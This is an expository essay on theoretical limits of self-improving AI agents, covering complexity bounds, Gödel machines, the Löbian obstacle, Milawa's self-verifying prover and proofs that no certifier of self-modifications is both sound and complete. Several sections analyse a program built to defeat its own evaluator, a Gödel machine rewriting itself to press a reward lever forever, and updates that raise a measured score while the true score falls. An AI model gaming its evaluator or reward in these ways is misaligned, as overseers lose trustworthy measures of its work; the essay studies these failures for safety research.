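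The bound also doesn't account for how long a program runs, so it is a poor guide to what a short program can achieve. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from their rules by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, yet the trained models are large and play better than any human. The bound implies that their weights contain little information beyond the rules, the algorithm and any random choices made during training. Finzi and colleagues think it would be wrong to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Kolmogorov complexity measures information for an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the weights from the rules.

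"From Entropy to Epiplexity" proposes a measure of information for observers with limited computing power. Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest description of some data within a limit on computation. One example is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer who could simulate every cell would need only those rules, but one with less computing power would have to learn which kinds of objects appear on the grid and how they move and collide. Similarly, a closed system can discover useful rules that were already consequences of its starting state.

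In 1971 Chaitin used program length to prove a version of Gödel's first theorem. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x. For every consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic, there is a number L such that F proves no statement of the form "K(x) > L", although this is true of all but finitely many strings x. The proof uses a program that searches F's derivations for one that ends in "K(x) > n" and then prints x. Suppose that the program takes 10,000 bits, plus 2 log₂ n bits to specify n. For n = 1,000,000, that is about 10,040 bits. If the search succeeded, F would have proved that x can't be printed by any program of a million bits or fewer, but this much shorter program would print it. F could prove that too by checking the program's run, so F would be inconsistent.

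A simple theory can prove statements about complex strings. Peano arithmetic, for example, proves "x = x" for every string x, including strings far more complex than its axioms. But by Chaitin's theorem, it cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit.

### What coin flips add

The bound no longer applies if the system can toss a coin. If it records a thousand fair tosses, the chance that the resulting string has a complexity of 980 or less is under one in a million. A thousand tosses can thus supply about as much information as a closed system could gain only after an astronomical number of steps.

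Coin tosses can even supply new axioms. If we toss a coin n times and call the result x, we can add the axiom "K(x) ≥ n − 1000" to Peano arithmetic. The axiom is false with probability less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and Chaitin's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it if n is large.

*Are Random Axioms Useful?* (Shen, 2011) shows that such axioms do not help to prove anything else of interest. Suppose a theory can prove that the new axiom is false for at most a fraction δ of the possible strings. Suppose also that a statement A, chosen before the coin is tossed, could be proved from the axiom for more than a fraction δ of the strings. The theory can then prove that the axiom is true for at least one of those strings. Since each of these axioms implies A, the theory can prove A without the coin toss.

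This ordinary proof may be extremely long, because it has to combine a separate case for each of those strings. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) gives evidence that random axioms can shorten proofs. If an ordinary proof only polynomially longer could always replace a proof that uses random axioms, two classes of problems, NP and PSPACE, would be the same. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer given suitable evidence. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Most complexity theorists think that these classes differ.

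Coin flips have a similar limit in computation. *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, by de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues (1956), proved that if a machine with a fair coin lists a particular set with any probability above zero, then an ordinary deterministic program can list that set too.

The proof is simplest when the machine succeeds more than half the time. An ordinary program simulates the machine on every possible sequence of tosses and lists an item once the sequences that lead to it have a total probability above one half. Exactly the correct items pass this test. If the machine succeeds less often, there is some series of opening tosses after which its chance of success exceeds one half. An ordinary program with those tosses written into it can then run the same simulation.

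*On Randomized Computational Models and Complexity Classes* (2024) reports that the theorem also covers a biased coin if the bias is a computable number. If the bias is not computable, a machine could estimate it from a long run of tosses and read information from its digits. Those digits might encode, for example, which programs halt.

The theorem applies to obtaining a particular set. If any of a large class of results will do, coin tosses can succeed where no program can. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) gives the simplest example, an endless series of tosses, which produces an uncomputable sequence with probability one. But the chance of producing any particular uncomputable sequence is zero. Even a particular finite rule of a thousand bits has only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of appearing in a thousand tosses, so a system needs some way of selecting among random proposals to benefit from them.

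### Oracles and answers that may change

Facts about complexity are much more useful when a reliable source supplies them than when a coin toss selects them. Shen considered adding the exact complexity K(x) of every string x to arithmetic. The enlarged theory proves every true universal statement, including Goldbach's conjecture if it is true. The complexities of all strings up to a given length are enough to calculate a time by which every program up to nearly that length will have halted, if it ever halts. No program can compute all these times, so a source of the complexity values would supply computing power as well as information.

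In 1939 Turing introduced oracles to study such sources. An oracle for a set A determines in one step whether a given number n belongs to A. A machine with an oracle for halting could settle Goldbach's conjecture by checking whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever halts.

Machines with an oracle for A also have a halting problem. The Turing jump of A, written A′, is the set of programs that halt when they receive their own text as input and can consult A. No program with access to A can decide membership in A′. If one could, reversing its answers as in the negated diagonal would give a program that halts on its own text exactly when it does not, a contradiction. The series A, A′, A″ and so on therefore never ends, and each new oracle lets programs decide a set that they could not decide with the previous one.

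An ordinary program can still reach the correct answer in every case of the halting problem if it may change its answers. Given a program P, it first answers "P never halts" and then starts to run P. If P halts, it changes the answer to "P halts". It changes its answer at most once for each program. But as long as the answer is "P never halts", this procedure does not establish whether that answer is final.

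The limit lemma, which Joseph Shoenfield published in 1959, determines what this kind of revision can achieve. Suppose that a program with access to A may revise each answer any finite number of times. The sets that such programs can settle are exactly those that a halting program can decide with access to A′. There are two directions to prove:

- From revisions to the jump: whether an answer ever changes after step t is a halting question, which A′ can settle. A program can ask this for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it learns that no more changes will come.
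- From the jump to revisions: a program that consults A′ asks only finitely many questions before it halts. Another program can repeatedly imitate it using the current guesses about which programs halt. Eventually all the relevant guesses are correct, and the result stops changing.

A system can therefore settle more questions without outside help than any halting process can, if "settle" only means that it eventually stays with the right answer. It cannot always determine when it has reached that answer. If a program could always compute a stage by which the answer was correct, it could run the revisions up to that stage and halt with the answer, so a halting process could settle the same questions.

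### When can an agent do without its teacher?

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026, preprint) applies these results to agents that learn from a teacher and revise their own methods. Lu uses A for the sources of answers available to the agent, and C(A) for the yes-or-no problems that a program with access to A can decide. The agent may rewrite its solver, its procedure for evaluating solvers, and even its procedure for making revisions. If a single program with access to A can carry out the whole process, any problem the process decides is in C(A). The proof adds an oracle to the simulation argument.

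The condition that a single program carries out the process matters because, for every question about halting, one of two trivial programs, "always yes" or "always no", gives the right answer. An agent that always picked the right one would solve the halting problem, but no program can always make that choice. If the agent also consults another source, E, anything it decides is computable from A and E together. A fixed file of training examples or model weights does not enlarge the class of questions that can be decided, because a program can contain any finite file.

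Lu emphasises that this "places no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement". C(A) includes every program that would eventually answer correctly, however slow. An agent can keep storing answers to a computable problem, and so answer more and more questions quickly, without ever leaving C(A).

Lu's main question is when one can remove the teacher with a guarantee that the agent will always answer correctly. In his smallest example, the answer depends on the last three binary digits of a number. The teacher has chosen some of these digits and answers 1 when an odd number of the chosen digits are 1. The learner knows this much but not which digits the teacher chose, so there are eight possible rules. Suppose the teacher has chosen the last two digits, and the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6:

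| Number | Last three digits | Rule using the last two digits | Rule using only the first of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

After three questions, two rules still fit all the answers, though they disagree about the number 1. The third question, about 6, was useless because adding the binary digits of 3 and 5 without carrying gives those of 6, so the answer for 6 is 1 exactly when the answers for 3 and 5 differ. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, only the correct rule remains, and the learner can answer correctly for every whole number without the teacher.

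With k digits there are 2ᵏ rules. Each answer can at best halve the number of remaining candidates, so the learner needs at least k questions in the worst case. Asking about 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on achieves this minimum. Lu's agent may instead keep rewriting its method for choosing questions, while a fixed, protected check rejects any question whose answer already follows from earlier ones.

The agent can recognise that it has finished because it knows how the possible rules are built. Lu proves that no general procedure can supply such a completion test for arbitrary programs. Imagine a procedure that takes any two programs, each of which returns 0 or 1 for every number, and produces a finite list of test numbers. If the two programs differ anywhere, they must differ on at least one number in the list. For any program P, we could then use the procedure as follows:

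1. Let the first program always return 0.
2. Let the second return 1 for the number t if P halts within t steps, and 0 otherwise.
3. Obtain the list of test numbers for this pair, and run the second program on each of them.

If P halts, the two programs differ somewhere, so the second must return 1 for some number in the list. If P never halts, the second program returns 0 for every number in the list. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem. If we already know that the two programs differ, this difficulty disappears, because a search will find a number that separates them. It also does not arise for the three-digit rules, where a direct argument provides the test.

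Lu also ran simulations with rules on 8, 12 or 16 digits, using 600 trials for each row of the next table. Most inputs in the lower two rows came from a restricted set, so some digit patterns were rare. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent stopped using the teacher under three different criteria:

| Inputs drawn from the full range | Statistical test for at most 2% error | Proof of the rule from inputs as they arrive | Proof of the rule from chosen questions |
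|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 88% | 76% | 100% |
| 1% | 90.67% | 4.83% | 100% |

When only 1% of inputs were rare, the agent seldom saw enough of them to prove which rule was correct before reaching its question limit. The statistical test still let it dismiss the teacher in most trials, and never with an error rate above 2%. However, the test required an average of 953 answers from the teacher, compared with 12 for chosen questions. A cruder criterion, under which the agent dismissed the teacher once its predictions stopped changing, was much less safe. In about a third of trials in the 10% condition, the agent's error rate was still above 2% when it dismissed the teacher.

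In another experiment, Lu changed which inputs were common and let an agent revise its method for choosing questions. With 12-digit rules, the revised method fixed the answers to an average of 50% of inputs during learning, compared with 9% for a method that stayed the same. A standard greedy method, which also did not revise itself, reached 53% with much less computation.

### Can a group of agents create information?

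*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, the preprint that proposed choosing successors partly through unproved commitments, uses Kolmogorov complexity to argue that fixed architectures have a limit. It considers a series of formal systems, each of which constructs the next, and requires the complexity of the whole history to keep growing in proportion to the number of systems. A fixed program with a fixed starting state cannot meet this requirement, because one can describe its first n systems by giving the program, the starting state and n. If that description takes 1,000 bits plus 2 log₂ n, and each system is supposed to add one new bit, the requirement has failed by the 2,000th system, because the history should have at least 2,000 bits of complexity but can be described in about 1,022.

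This proof is correct, but it assumes that open-ended intelligence requires such growth in complexity. If open-endedness means always being able to prove more, Myhill's line of machines, described earlier, is a counterexample, because a short program and the number n are enough to describe the first n machines. Conversely, one could extend a theory by repeatedly finding a sentence it leaves undecided and tossing a coin to decide whether to add that sentence or its negation as an axiom. The history would almost certainly gain complexity at the required rate, but the theory would soon contain false axioms.

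The preprint lists four things that could change to avoid the limit: the system's language, its transition rules, its description of itself and the external information it receives. Only external information helps, because if a fixed program changes any of the other three, that program, its starting state and n are still enough to describe the whole history.

The preprint correctly argues that connecting a finite number of closed agents does not remove the limit. Three deterministic agents with 1,000 possible states each have a billion joint states, so they must return to an earlier joint state within a billion steps and repeat from there. The preprint proposes a shared external memory with no size limit, which can prevent this repetition. But if only the agents write to the memory, it adds space without supplying any information of its own. The combined system is then like a Turing machine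 with its tape, and the complexity bound still applies, as it does to a closed system that trains a model on its own output.

An agent can still learn a great deal from the others. If one agent starts with a million bits that another lacks, it can pass them on, although the group gains nothing. The preprint also describes agents that notice different signals in their environment and exchange what they find. This exchange can keep adding information indefinitely, but only if new information keeps arriving from the environment.

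### Where a standard of judgement comes from

More information and computing power do not always enable a system to work out what to aim for. In Lu's example, a person privately chooses 0 or 1, and an agent must return that number. If everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases, no amount of computation or self-revision can guarantee success. One truthful message from the person is enough, with no further contact. The agent needs the person only if no other source reveals the choice.

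In this example, the task already includes the standard, which is to match the person's choice, and the message supplies a missing fact. A standard also has to affect what the system does. Storing the sentence "shorter proofs are better" does not change how a program behaves if it never compares proofs by length, just as writing down C did not make the Tortoise accept Z. Someone must build in a mechanism that applies the standard, or an existing process must produce one. A system can use its present standard to choose another, but it cannot have chosen its first standard this way.

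*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* criticises current AI systems for getting their purposes from people, through tasks, reward signals or prompts. It proposes an agent that develops new purposes when it has nearly exhausted its present ones. But the agent's designers would still supply the instruction to develop new purposes and the threshold for doing so. The proposal's standard is also incomplete, because it doesn't determine which of several acceptable purposes the agent should adopt.

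Some standards, such as "add an arithmetical axiom only if it is true", are easy to state but impossible for a program to apply in every case. A program has to use a narrower standard, such as adding only the consistency statements of a sound theory.

### Moving the boundary

Whether a contribution comes from outside also depends on what we count as the system. A camera's images come from outside the program that receives them, but from inside a system that includes the camera and the room. Lu's results likewise allow us to count a teacher either among the agent's basic resources or as an additional source.

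If we include the whole environment as part of the system, and it develops deterministically by computable laws, the complexity bound applies to the whole. A program inside it can still gain information from its surroundings. A part can even be more complex than the whole. A short program can print every possible thousand-page book, but printing only one particular random book requires a much longer program, because the program has to specify which book. A universe with a simple description could therefore contain agents with very complex rules.

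If some physical events are truly random, information can increase even when the boundary includes everything and nothing outside can supply it. Step 3 then fails if "new" means containing new information. Random events also fit step 5's description of a source that no rules govern, apart from laws of probability. But a coin or a radioactive atom is not a higher level that describes or judges the system's rules, and such a source does not have to be a person, although Keller's hypothesis would suggest that it does.

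An environment could supply uncomputable answers only if it contained an uncomputable process. Lu proves that no finite list of yes-or-no answers can by itself show that such a process exists, because some computable source would give the same answers. For the same reason, a finite record of what people have said or created cannot by itself prove Keller's hypothesis about human thinking.

If the boundary includes everything, a system's standards also originate inside it, in designers, earlier versions or the processes that produced them. "Outside" can then mean only the starting state, the physical laws and, if any events are random, chance. None of these needs a higher system of rules to put it into effect.

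## Can a system certify its own successor?

Each of Myhill's machines, described earlier, builds a successor that can prove more than it can. But no machine can prove that its successor is consistent, because such a proof would also establish the machine's own consistency. Producing a new rule is therefore different from knowing that it is safe to adopt. A program that prints every string eventually produces every rule, good or bad. Choosing among them requires a certifier, a procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed change.

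When a system certifies its own successor, the part that does the certifying may also change. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as separate from its environment, so the agent never has to reason about itself. A self-modifying agent has to reason about itself because it must predict what its future code will do.

### The Gödel machine

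Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with two components, a problem solver that deals with the environment and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms that describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- what the memory contains at the start, including the program itself
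- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs
- which events bring rewards and what each action costs
- the utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life
- the usual laws of arithmetic, probability and strings.

Describing the program within the program involves no circularity, because Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program obtain its own text.

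The searcher runs short programs that build proofs. They can change a proof only by adding an axiom, applying an inference rule to earlier lines, recording an observed fact about memory or deleting a line, so no invalid line can enter. They can also write a candidate program, called switchprog. The searcher divides its time among the proof-building programs according to probabilities fixed in advance. If one of them would find a proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most a constant times f steps, although the constant may be enormous.

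Switchprog takes over only after the searcher proves a "target theorem" of the form

u(state at time t, switch on) > u(state at time t, switch off).

While the switch is off, the machine carries on as before, including its search for better rewrites. If the searcher proves a target theorem before time t, the machine turns the switch on. At time t, control passes to switchprog, which may overwrite the entire program, including the searcher.

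Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that any such rewrite is better than waiting for the searcher to find another one. The "switch off" side of the inequality already includes every rewrite that the unchanged machine would find later, so if waiting were at least as good, the target theorem would be false. Because the "switch on" side also includes every rewrite that the successor will make, Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no separate meta-level to evaluate its own method of evaluation.

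"Optimal" here is relative to the current searcher, so a much better program that this searcher would never find does not count. The theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is not enough. For example, consistent axioms could wrongly state that pressing a certain lever brings the highest possible reward, and the machine could then prove that it should rewrite itself to press the lever forever. The axioms must not lead to false target theorems, and the machine cannot prove that they don't without relying on those same axioms.

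Even with true axioms, the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Suppose a rewrite would double its speed but also shut it down if it ever found a contradiction in its axioms, and the shutdown would lose more than the extra speed could gain. If the axioms are consistent, the shutdown never happens and the rewrite is pure gain. But to prove this, the machine would have to prove that its axioms are consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot.

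Schmidhuber is not troubled by this limit because he thinks people cannot do much without a proof either. But people adopt many changes because tests support them, and so does a later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine. Schmidhuber also suggests that some useful rewrites may have easy proofs, although he grants that we usually cannot tell in advance whether a provably good change exists. His example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Such a change would surely save more time than it takes to install, but proving this is harder than it looks.

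### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for agents that act only on proofs and may build other agents of the same kind. They called it the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive it for an agent with a default action and an untrusted program that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in a theory T, that the action is at least as good as the default.

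Suppose the suggestion is to build a successor of the same design, which will act on proofs in a theory T′. The parent could try to justify this in T as follows:

1. The successor's default action is at least as good as the parent's.
2. According to its code, the successor will take either its default action or an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
3. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
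4. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the parent's default action.

We can assume that T proves line 1, and the parent can establish line 2 by reading the successor's code. Line 3 is a reflection principle for T′. If T′ is the same theory as T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only when it already proves A. To get line 3 for every action, T would therefore have to prove that no possible action is worse than the default. A sound theory can prove this only if it is true, so if any action is worse than the default, the parent cannot use this argument even to approve an exact copy of itself.

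Certifying a successor is difficult because the parent must approve it before knowing what it will do. If the parent could see the successor's actual proof, it could check each line and accept the conclusion. But if the parent had to work out every future decision in advance, it would gain little from building a more capable successor.

Adding an axiom to T stating that T's own theorems are true would make T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem using an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed at some time. It can press the button now or leave the decision to an identical copy of itself. It reasons that the copy will either press the button or prove that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that either outcome would achieve its goal, so it waits. Every copy reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

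This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle blocks this bad argument, but it also blocks good arguments for harmless rewrites. A satisfactory solution would have to block only the bad ones.

Gödel machines face the same obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares add that such a machine cannot easily prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on as before, because it cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the machine might later "prove" a target theorem for any program, and that program might by luck be the best one possible. The machine would have to show that the proposed rewrite is better than even that outcome. This problem also undermines Schmidhuber's example of the faster searcher.

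But the argument does not rule out every rewrite. If pressing the lever brings the highest possible reward at every step, then each step spent searching loses a reward that the machine cannot make up later, so it can prove that it should start pressing at once. A machine with a known lifetime in a predictable world could also, in principle, compute both futures step by step, though this would usually take longer than the futures themselves.

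### What the escapes give up

The simplest workaround is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add the uniform reflection principle for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that the theorems of T₆ are true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. The chain ends after seven rewrites, when the successor uses T₀.

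This is a progression of theories in reverse. An agent could start with a theory that combines all the finite levels and choose a successor at any one of them, such as the millionth. Each later successor would then have to be at a lower level than the one before. Even if the agent starts at a higher ordinal, the chain must end, because no sequence of ordinals can descend forever.

Fallenstein found a way to avoid the countdown for one kind of statement. In 2013 she constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that certain theorems of the next are true. These theorems have the form "for every number n, A(n)", where a program can check each instance, such as "for every n, the AI does not destroy the world in the first n steps". An agent that needs only such guarantees can approve an unlimited number of rewrites, but it gives up general trust in its successors' other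 conclusions. The argument for waiting fails because "somebody will press the button at some time" does not have this form.

Comparisons of total reward can have the required form if later rewards count for less. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the weights of all future steps have a finite sum. An action is then at least as good as the default exactly when, for all m and n,

(weighted reward from the action up to step m) + (total weight of all steps after m) ≥ (weighted reward from the default up to step n).

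The second term accounts for the highest possible rewards after step m. If the rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights are computable fractions, a program can check each instance.

Parametric theories let every generation use the same axioms. Such a theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and axioms of the form "if κ is above 0 and this theory proves A(κ), then A(κ−1)". Suppose an agent must stay idle, which is harmless, unless it can prove that an action will lead to no disaster for κ steps. A parent agent under this rule considers taking one harmless step and then handing over to a successor that follows the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, if the successor acts, it has proved that its action will lead to no disaster for κ steps, and the axiom lets the parent conclude that there will be none for κ−1 steps. Adding the first harmless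 step gives the κ steps that the parent needs.

Löb's theorem does not block this reasoning, because the axiom leads from a proof of A(κ) only to A(κ−1). If the theory's other axioms are sound, induction shows that the whole theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If all the theorems are true when κ is n, then the new axioms are true when κ is n+1, and so are all the theorems.

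According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such agents can always build others like themselves. The chain does not have to end with one of them discovering that κ is too small, because they never discover anything about κ. But this method gives them only conditional guarantees, such as "if κ is at least 1,000, there will be no disaster for 1,000 steps". Removing the condition requires knowing that the theory is sound for every κ, which the theory cannot prove about itself.

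Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others proposed a system that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. If the probability of A lies strictly between two fractions, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below one half". If G's probability were below one half, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is G itself, a contradiction. If it were above one half, the system would assign probability 1 to G being false, so G's probability would be 0, again a contradiction. G's probability must therefore be exactly one half, but the system cannot assign probability 1 to the statement that it is. In general, the system can bound its own probabilities as tightly as required, but cannot always identify their exact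 values with certainty. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system still faces the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

An agent can also drop the demand for certainty and choose whatever successor it expects to do best. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which expected-utility maximisers preserve their properties when they modify themselves. Such an agent gives up proof that its successor is safe, and its expectations are only as accurate as its probabilities.

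Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. It works like a betting market in which no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. As the program keeps computing, it comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable on average. But its guarantees only describe the long run, so they do not establish that it is reliable when it has to approve a successor. The follow-up works listed in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* include "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" (2018).

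A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on these problems, suggests keeping the meta-level fixed while the system below it becomes more powerful. A theorem prover from 2009 already does something similar.

### How Milawa replaces its own proof checker

Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. His dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, begins by observing that people can easily check that a simple proof checker is correct, but large proofs require sophisticated software that is much harder to trust. Milawa therefore starts with a simple checker, Level 1, which accepts only the most primitive steps. It then replaces this checker with increasingly powerful ones, up to Level 11, that accept much larger steps.

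Before each replacement, the current checker must accept a proof that the new one is faithful. According to Kookamara, the website that hosts Milawa's documentation, a faithful checker accepts only formulas that Level 1 could accept. Moore explains in *Milawa* that whenever the final prover accepts a formula as proved, a Level 1 proof exists, although nobody has to generate it.

Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because the claim it proves about a new checker is weaker than the one the agents needed. If □A means that Level 1's rules can derive A, the two claims are:

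- Milawa proves: if the new checker accepts A, then □A.
- The agents needed: if the successor has a proof of A, then A.

Löb's theorem limits proofs of □A → A, but it does not prevent a theory from proving that one set of rules accepts only what another can derive. Milawa can prove this by showing how to replace each large step with primitive ones. Every checker works in the same theory, so the theory does not weaken from one checker to the next. The new rules are admissible, so they can shorten proofs without adding theorems.

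The designers still need a reason to believe Level 1. Davis and Myreen (2015) provide one in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. They used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line kernel follows that logic, and that the software running the kernel executes it correctly. Their result still depends on HOL4, on about 200 lines of unverified code, and on the physical processor behaving as they modeled it.

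An agent could adopt the same approach by approving any successor that takes only actions the agent itself would have approved. But faithfulness does not guarantee progress. A checker that rejected every formula would also be faithful. An agent that wants the button pressed could hand over to an exact copy, which would take only actions the agent would have approved, and the button might never be pressed. Milawa's method works well when the aim is never to accept anything false, but it is not enough for an agent that also has to get something done.

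### Why no certifier is both sound and complete

Most AI developers evaluate changes with test suites, reward models or automated reviewers and don't require a formal proof. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask what any such automatic procedure can guarantee. In their basic model, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A certifier is sound if it accepts only changes that raise the score, and complete if it accepts all of them.

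They prove that no certifier is both. Take any certifier V and a current program p that outputs 0. By Kleene's theorem, we can write a program q with these instructions:

"Run V on the proposal to replace p with q. If V accepts, output 0. If V rejects, output 1."

If V accepts q, q scores 0 and is no improvement. If V rejects q, q scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement.

This is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem is that no program can decide for every program whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To prove this, we first assume that some program g has the property and that a program that never answers lacks it. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then behaves like g. The new program has the property exactly when M halts, so a procedure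 that could always tell whether a program has the property would solve the halting problem. If the program that never answers has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property. Once we fix p as a program that outputs 0, "q improves on p" is a property of q's behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

Moser and colleagues argue that their proof contributes an explicit candidate that defeats the certifier. This candidate usefully illustrates how a program can exploit its evaluator, but a standard proof of Rice's theorem constructs the same kind of program.

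Their next theorem shows that no searcher can always halt, return an improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, and otherwise report that it found none. The searcher receives the current program and the code of a program that generates the list. In their proof, the list contains one special proposal, followed by endless copies of the current program. The special proposal outputs 0 if the searcher chooses it and 1 if not, so the searcher either returns a proposal that fails or misses the only improvement.

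Moser and colleagues say this goes beyond Rice's theorem, because a searcher does not have to judge every proposal. But the halting problem gives a simpler proof. For any program M, let the special proposal be "run M, then output 1". It is an improvement exactly when M halts, so a perfect searcher would solve the halting problem. Moser and colleagues note that their construction fails if proposals cannot depend on the certifier. The halting proof still works under that restriction, because its proposal does not depend on the searcher's decision, so the restriction alone does not make a sound and complete certifier possible.

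Random choices don't help either. Suppose a certifier tosses coins, always halts, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most one third. The simulation described earlier for coin-tossing machines would turn it into an ordinary certifier that is both sound and complete, which cannot exist. Hiding the certifier's code may prevent a particular attacker from finding a proposal that defeats it, but such a proposal still exists.

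Moser and colleagues exempt certifiers that consult a person, since a person is not a program that always halts. Human advice would overcome the theorem only if people could settle questions that no program can. A person can still help, for example by supplying a missing fact or a better standard.

### What certifiers can guarantee

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a certifier that rejects everything is sound. A more useful certifier accepts a change only if it comes with a valid proof of improvement in a sound theory, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues prove that such a certifier will miss infinitely many improvements. With their simple score, it misses an improvement only when the current program runs forever and the theory cannot prove that it does. If the current program is known to output 0, running a better program until it outputs 1 proves the improvement. With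 a more demanding score, such as whether a program answers every possible input correctly, the certifier can also miss improvements because the theory cannot prove enough about the new program.

When evaluation is limited, a searcher can find every improvement detectable within the limits. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, and the searcher considers only a fixed number of proposals, each produced within a time limit. The searcher can then run every proposal up to the limit and return the first that raises the score. A proposal can no longer defeat the searcher by running it and doing the opposite, because the searcher takes longer than the time limit, so any proposal that runs it will time out and score 0.

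These guarantees cover only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Program | Correct within the time limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
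| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow correct answer and replaces another with a wrong answer. The certifier accepts every update because the slow answers never reach it. No proposal refers to the certifier or is designed to deceive it. Whether the updates do harm depends on the user, since someone who needs answers within the time limit would prefer the final program.

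Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost answers in this example. But whatever the limit, one can construct another series whose slow answers take longer.

### A tower of verifiers

If a certifier needs checking, a second certifier could check it, and a third could check the second. In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that such a tower of certifiers can never certify a general AI system. The argument depends on an earlier theorem about self-modification.

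That theorem states that, for certain methods of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will leave the program's safety status unchanged. The proof correctly applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe. The preprint also claims that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. Neither conclusion follows from the theorem, and a single counterexample refutes both.

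Call a program safe if it answers every input with an even number. Let each modification produce a successor that, whatever its input, starts by running the old program on input 0:

- If the old program answers 0, the successor answers 1.
- If the old program gives any other answer, the successor runs it again on the actual input and adds 2 to the result.
- If the old program never answers input 0, the successor never answers anything.

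This method meets the conditions of the theorem, because it can turn a safe program into an unsafe one, and a program that never answers stays unsafe. But if we know a program is safe, we can run it on input 0 to predict whether its successor will be safe. For example, a program that always answers 2 is followed by programs that always answer 4, 6, 8 and so on. We can prove that all of these successors are safe, even though each behaves differently from the last.

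Even the preprint's example conflicts with the first conclusion. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and each modification produces a program that answers no input except possibly 0. The successor of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, and an algorithm can predict this by always outputting "unsafe".

The argument about the tower then runs as follows:

1. A supervisor that can fully check a general AI system must itself be a general, self-modifying system.
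2. No algorithm can decide whether such a supervisor will remain correct.
3. Adding another supervisor reproduces the problem one level up.
4. So no finite tower can certify the system at the bottom, and an infinite tower has no certified level from which to start.

Milawa is evidence against line 1. Checking a proof can be much simpler than finding one, and a supervisor can require the system below it to supply the proof. The supervisor also doesn't have to modify itself. In line 2, a theorem about programs as a class is treated as if it applied to each program. Davis and Myreen proved the correctness of software that can run Lisp programs in general, so a general-purpose system can be proved correct.

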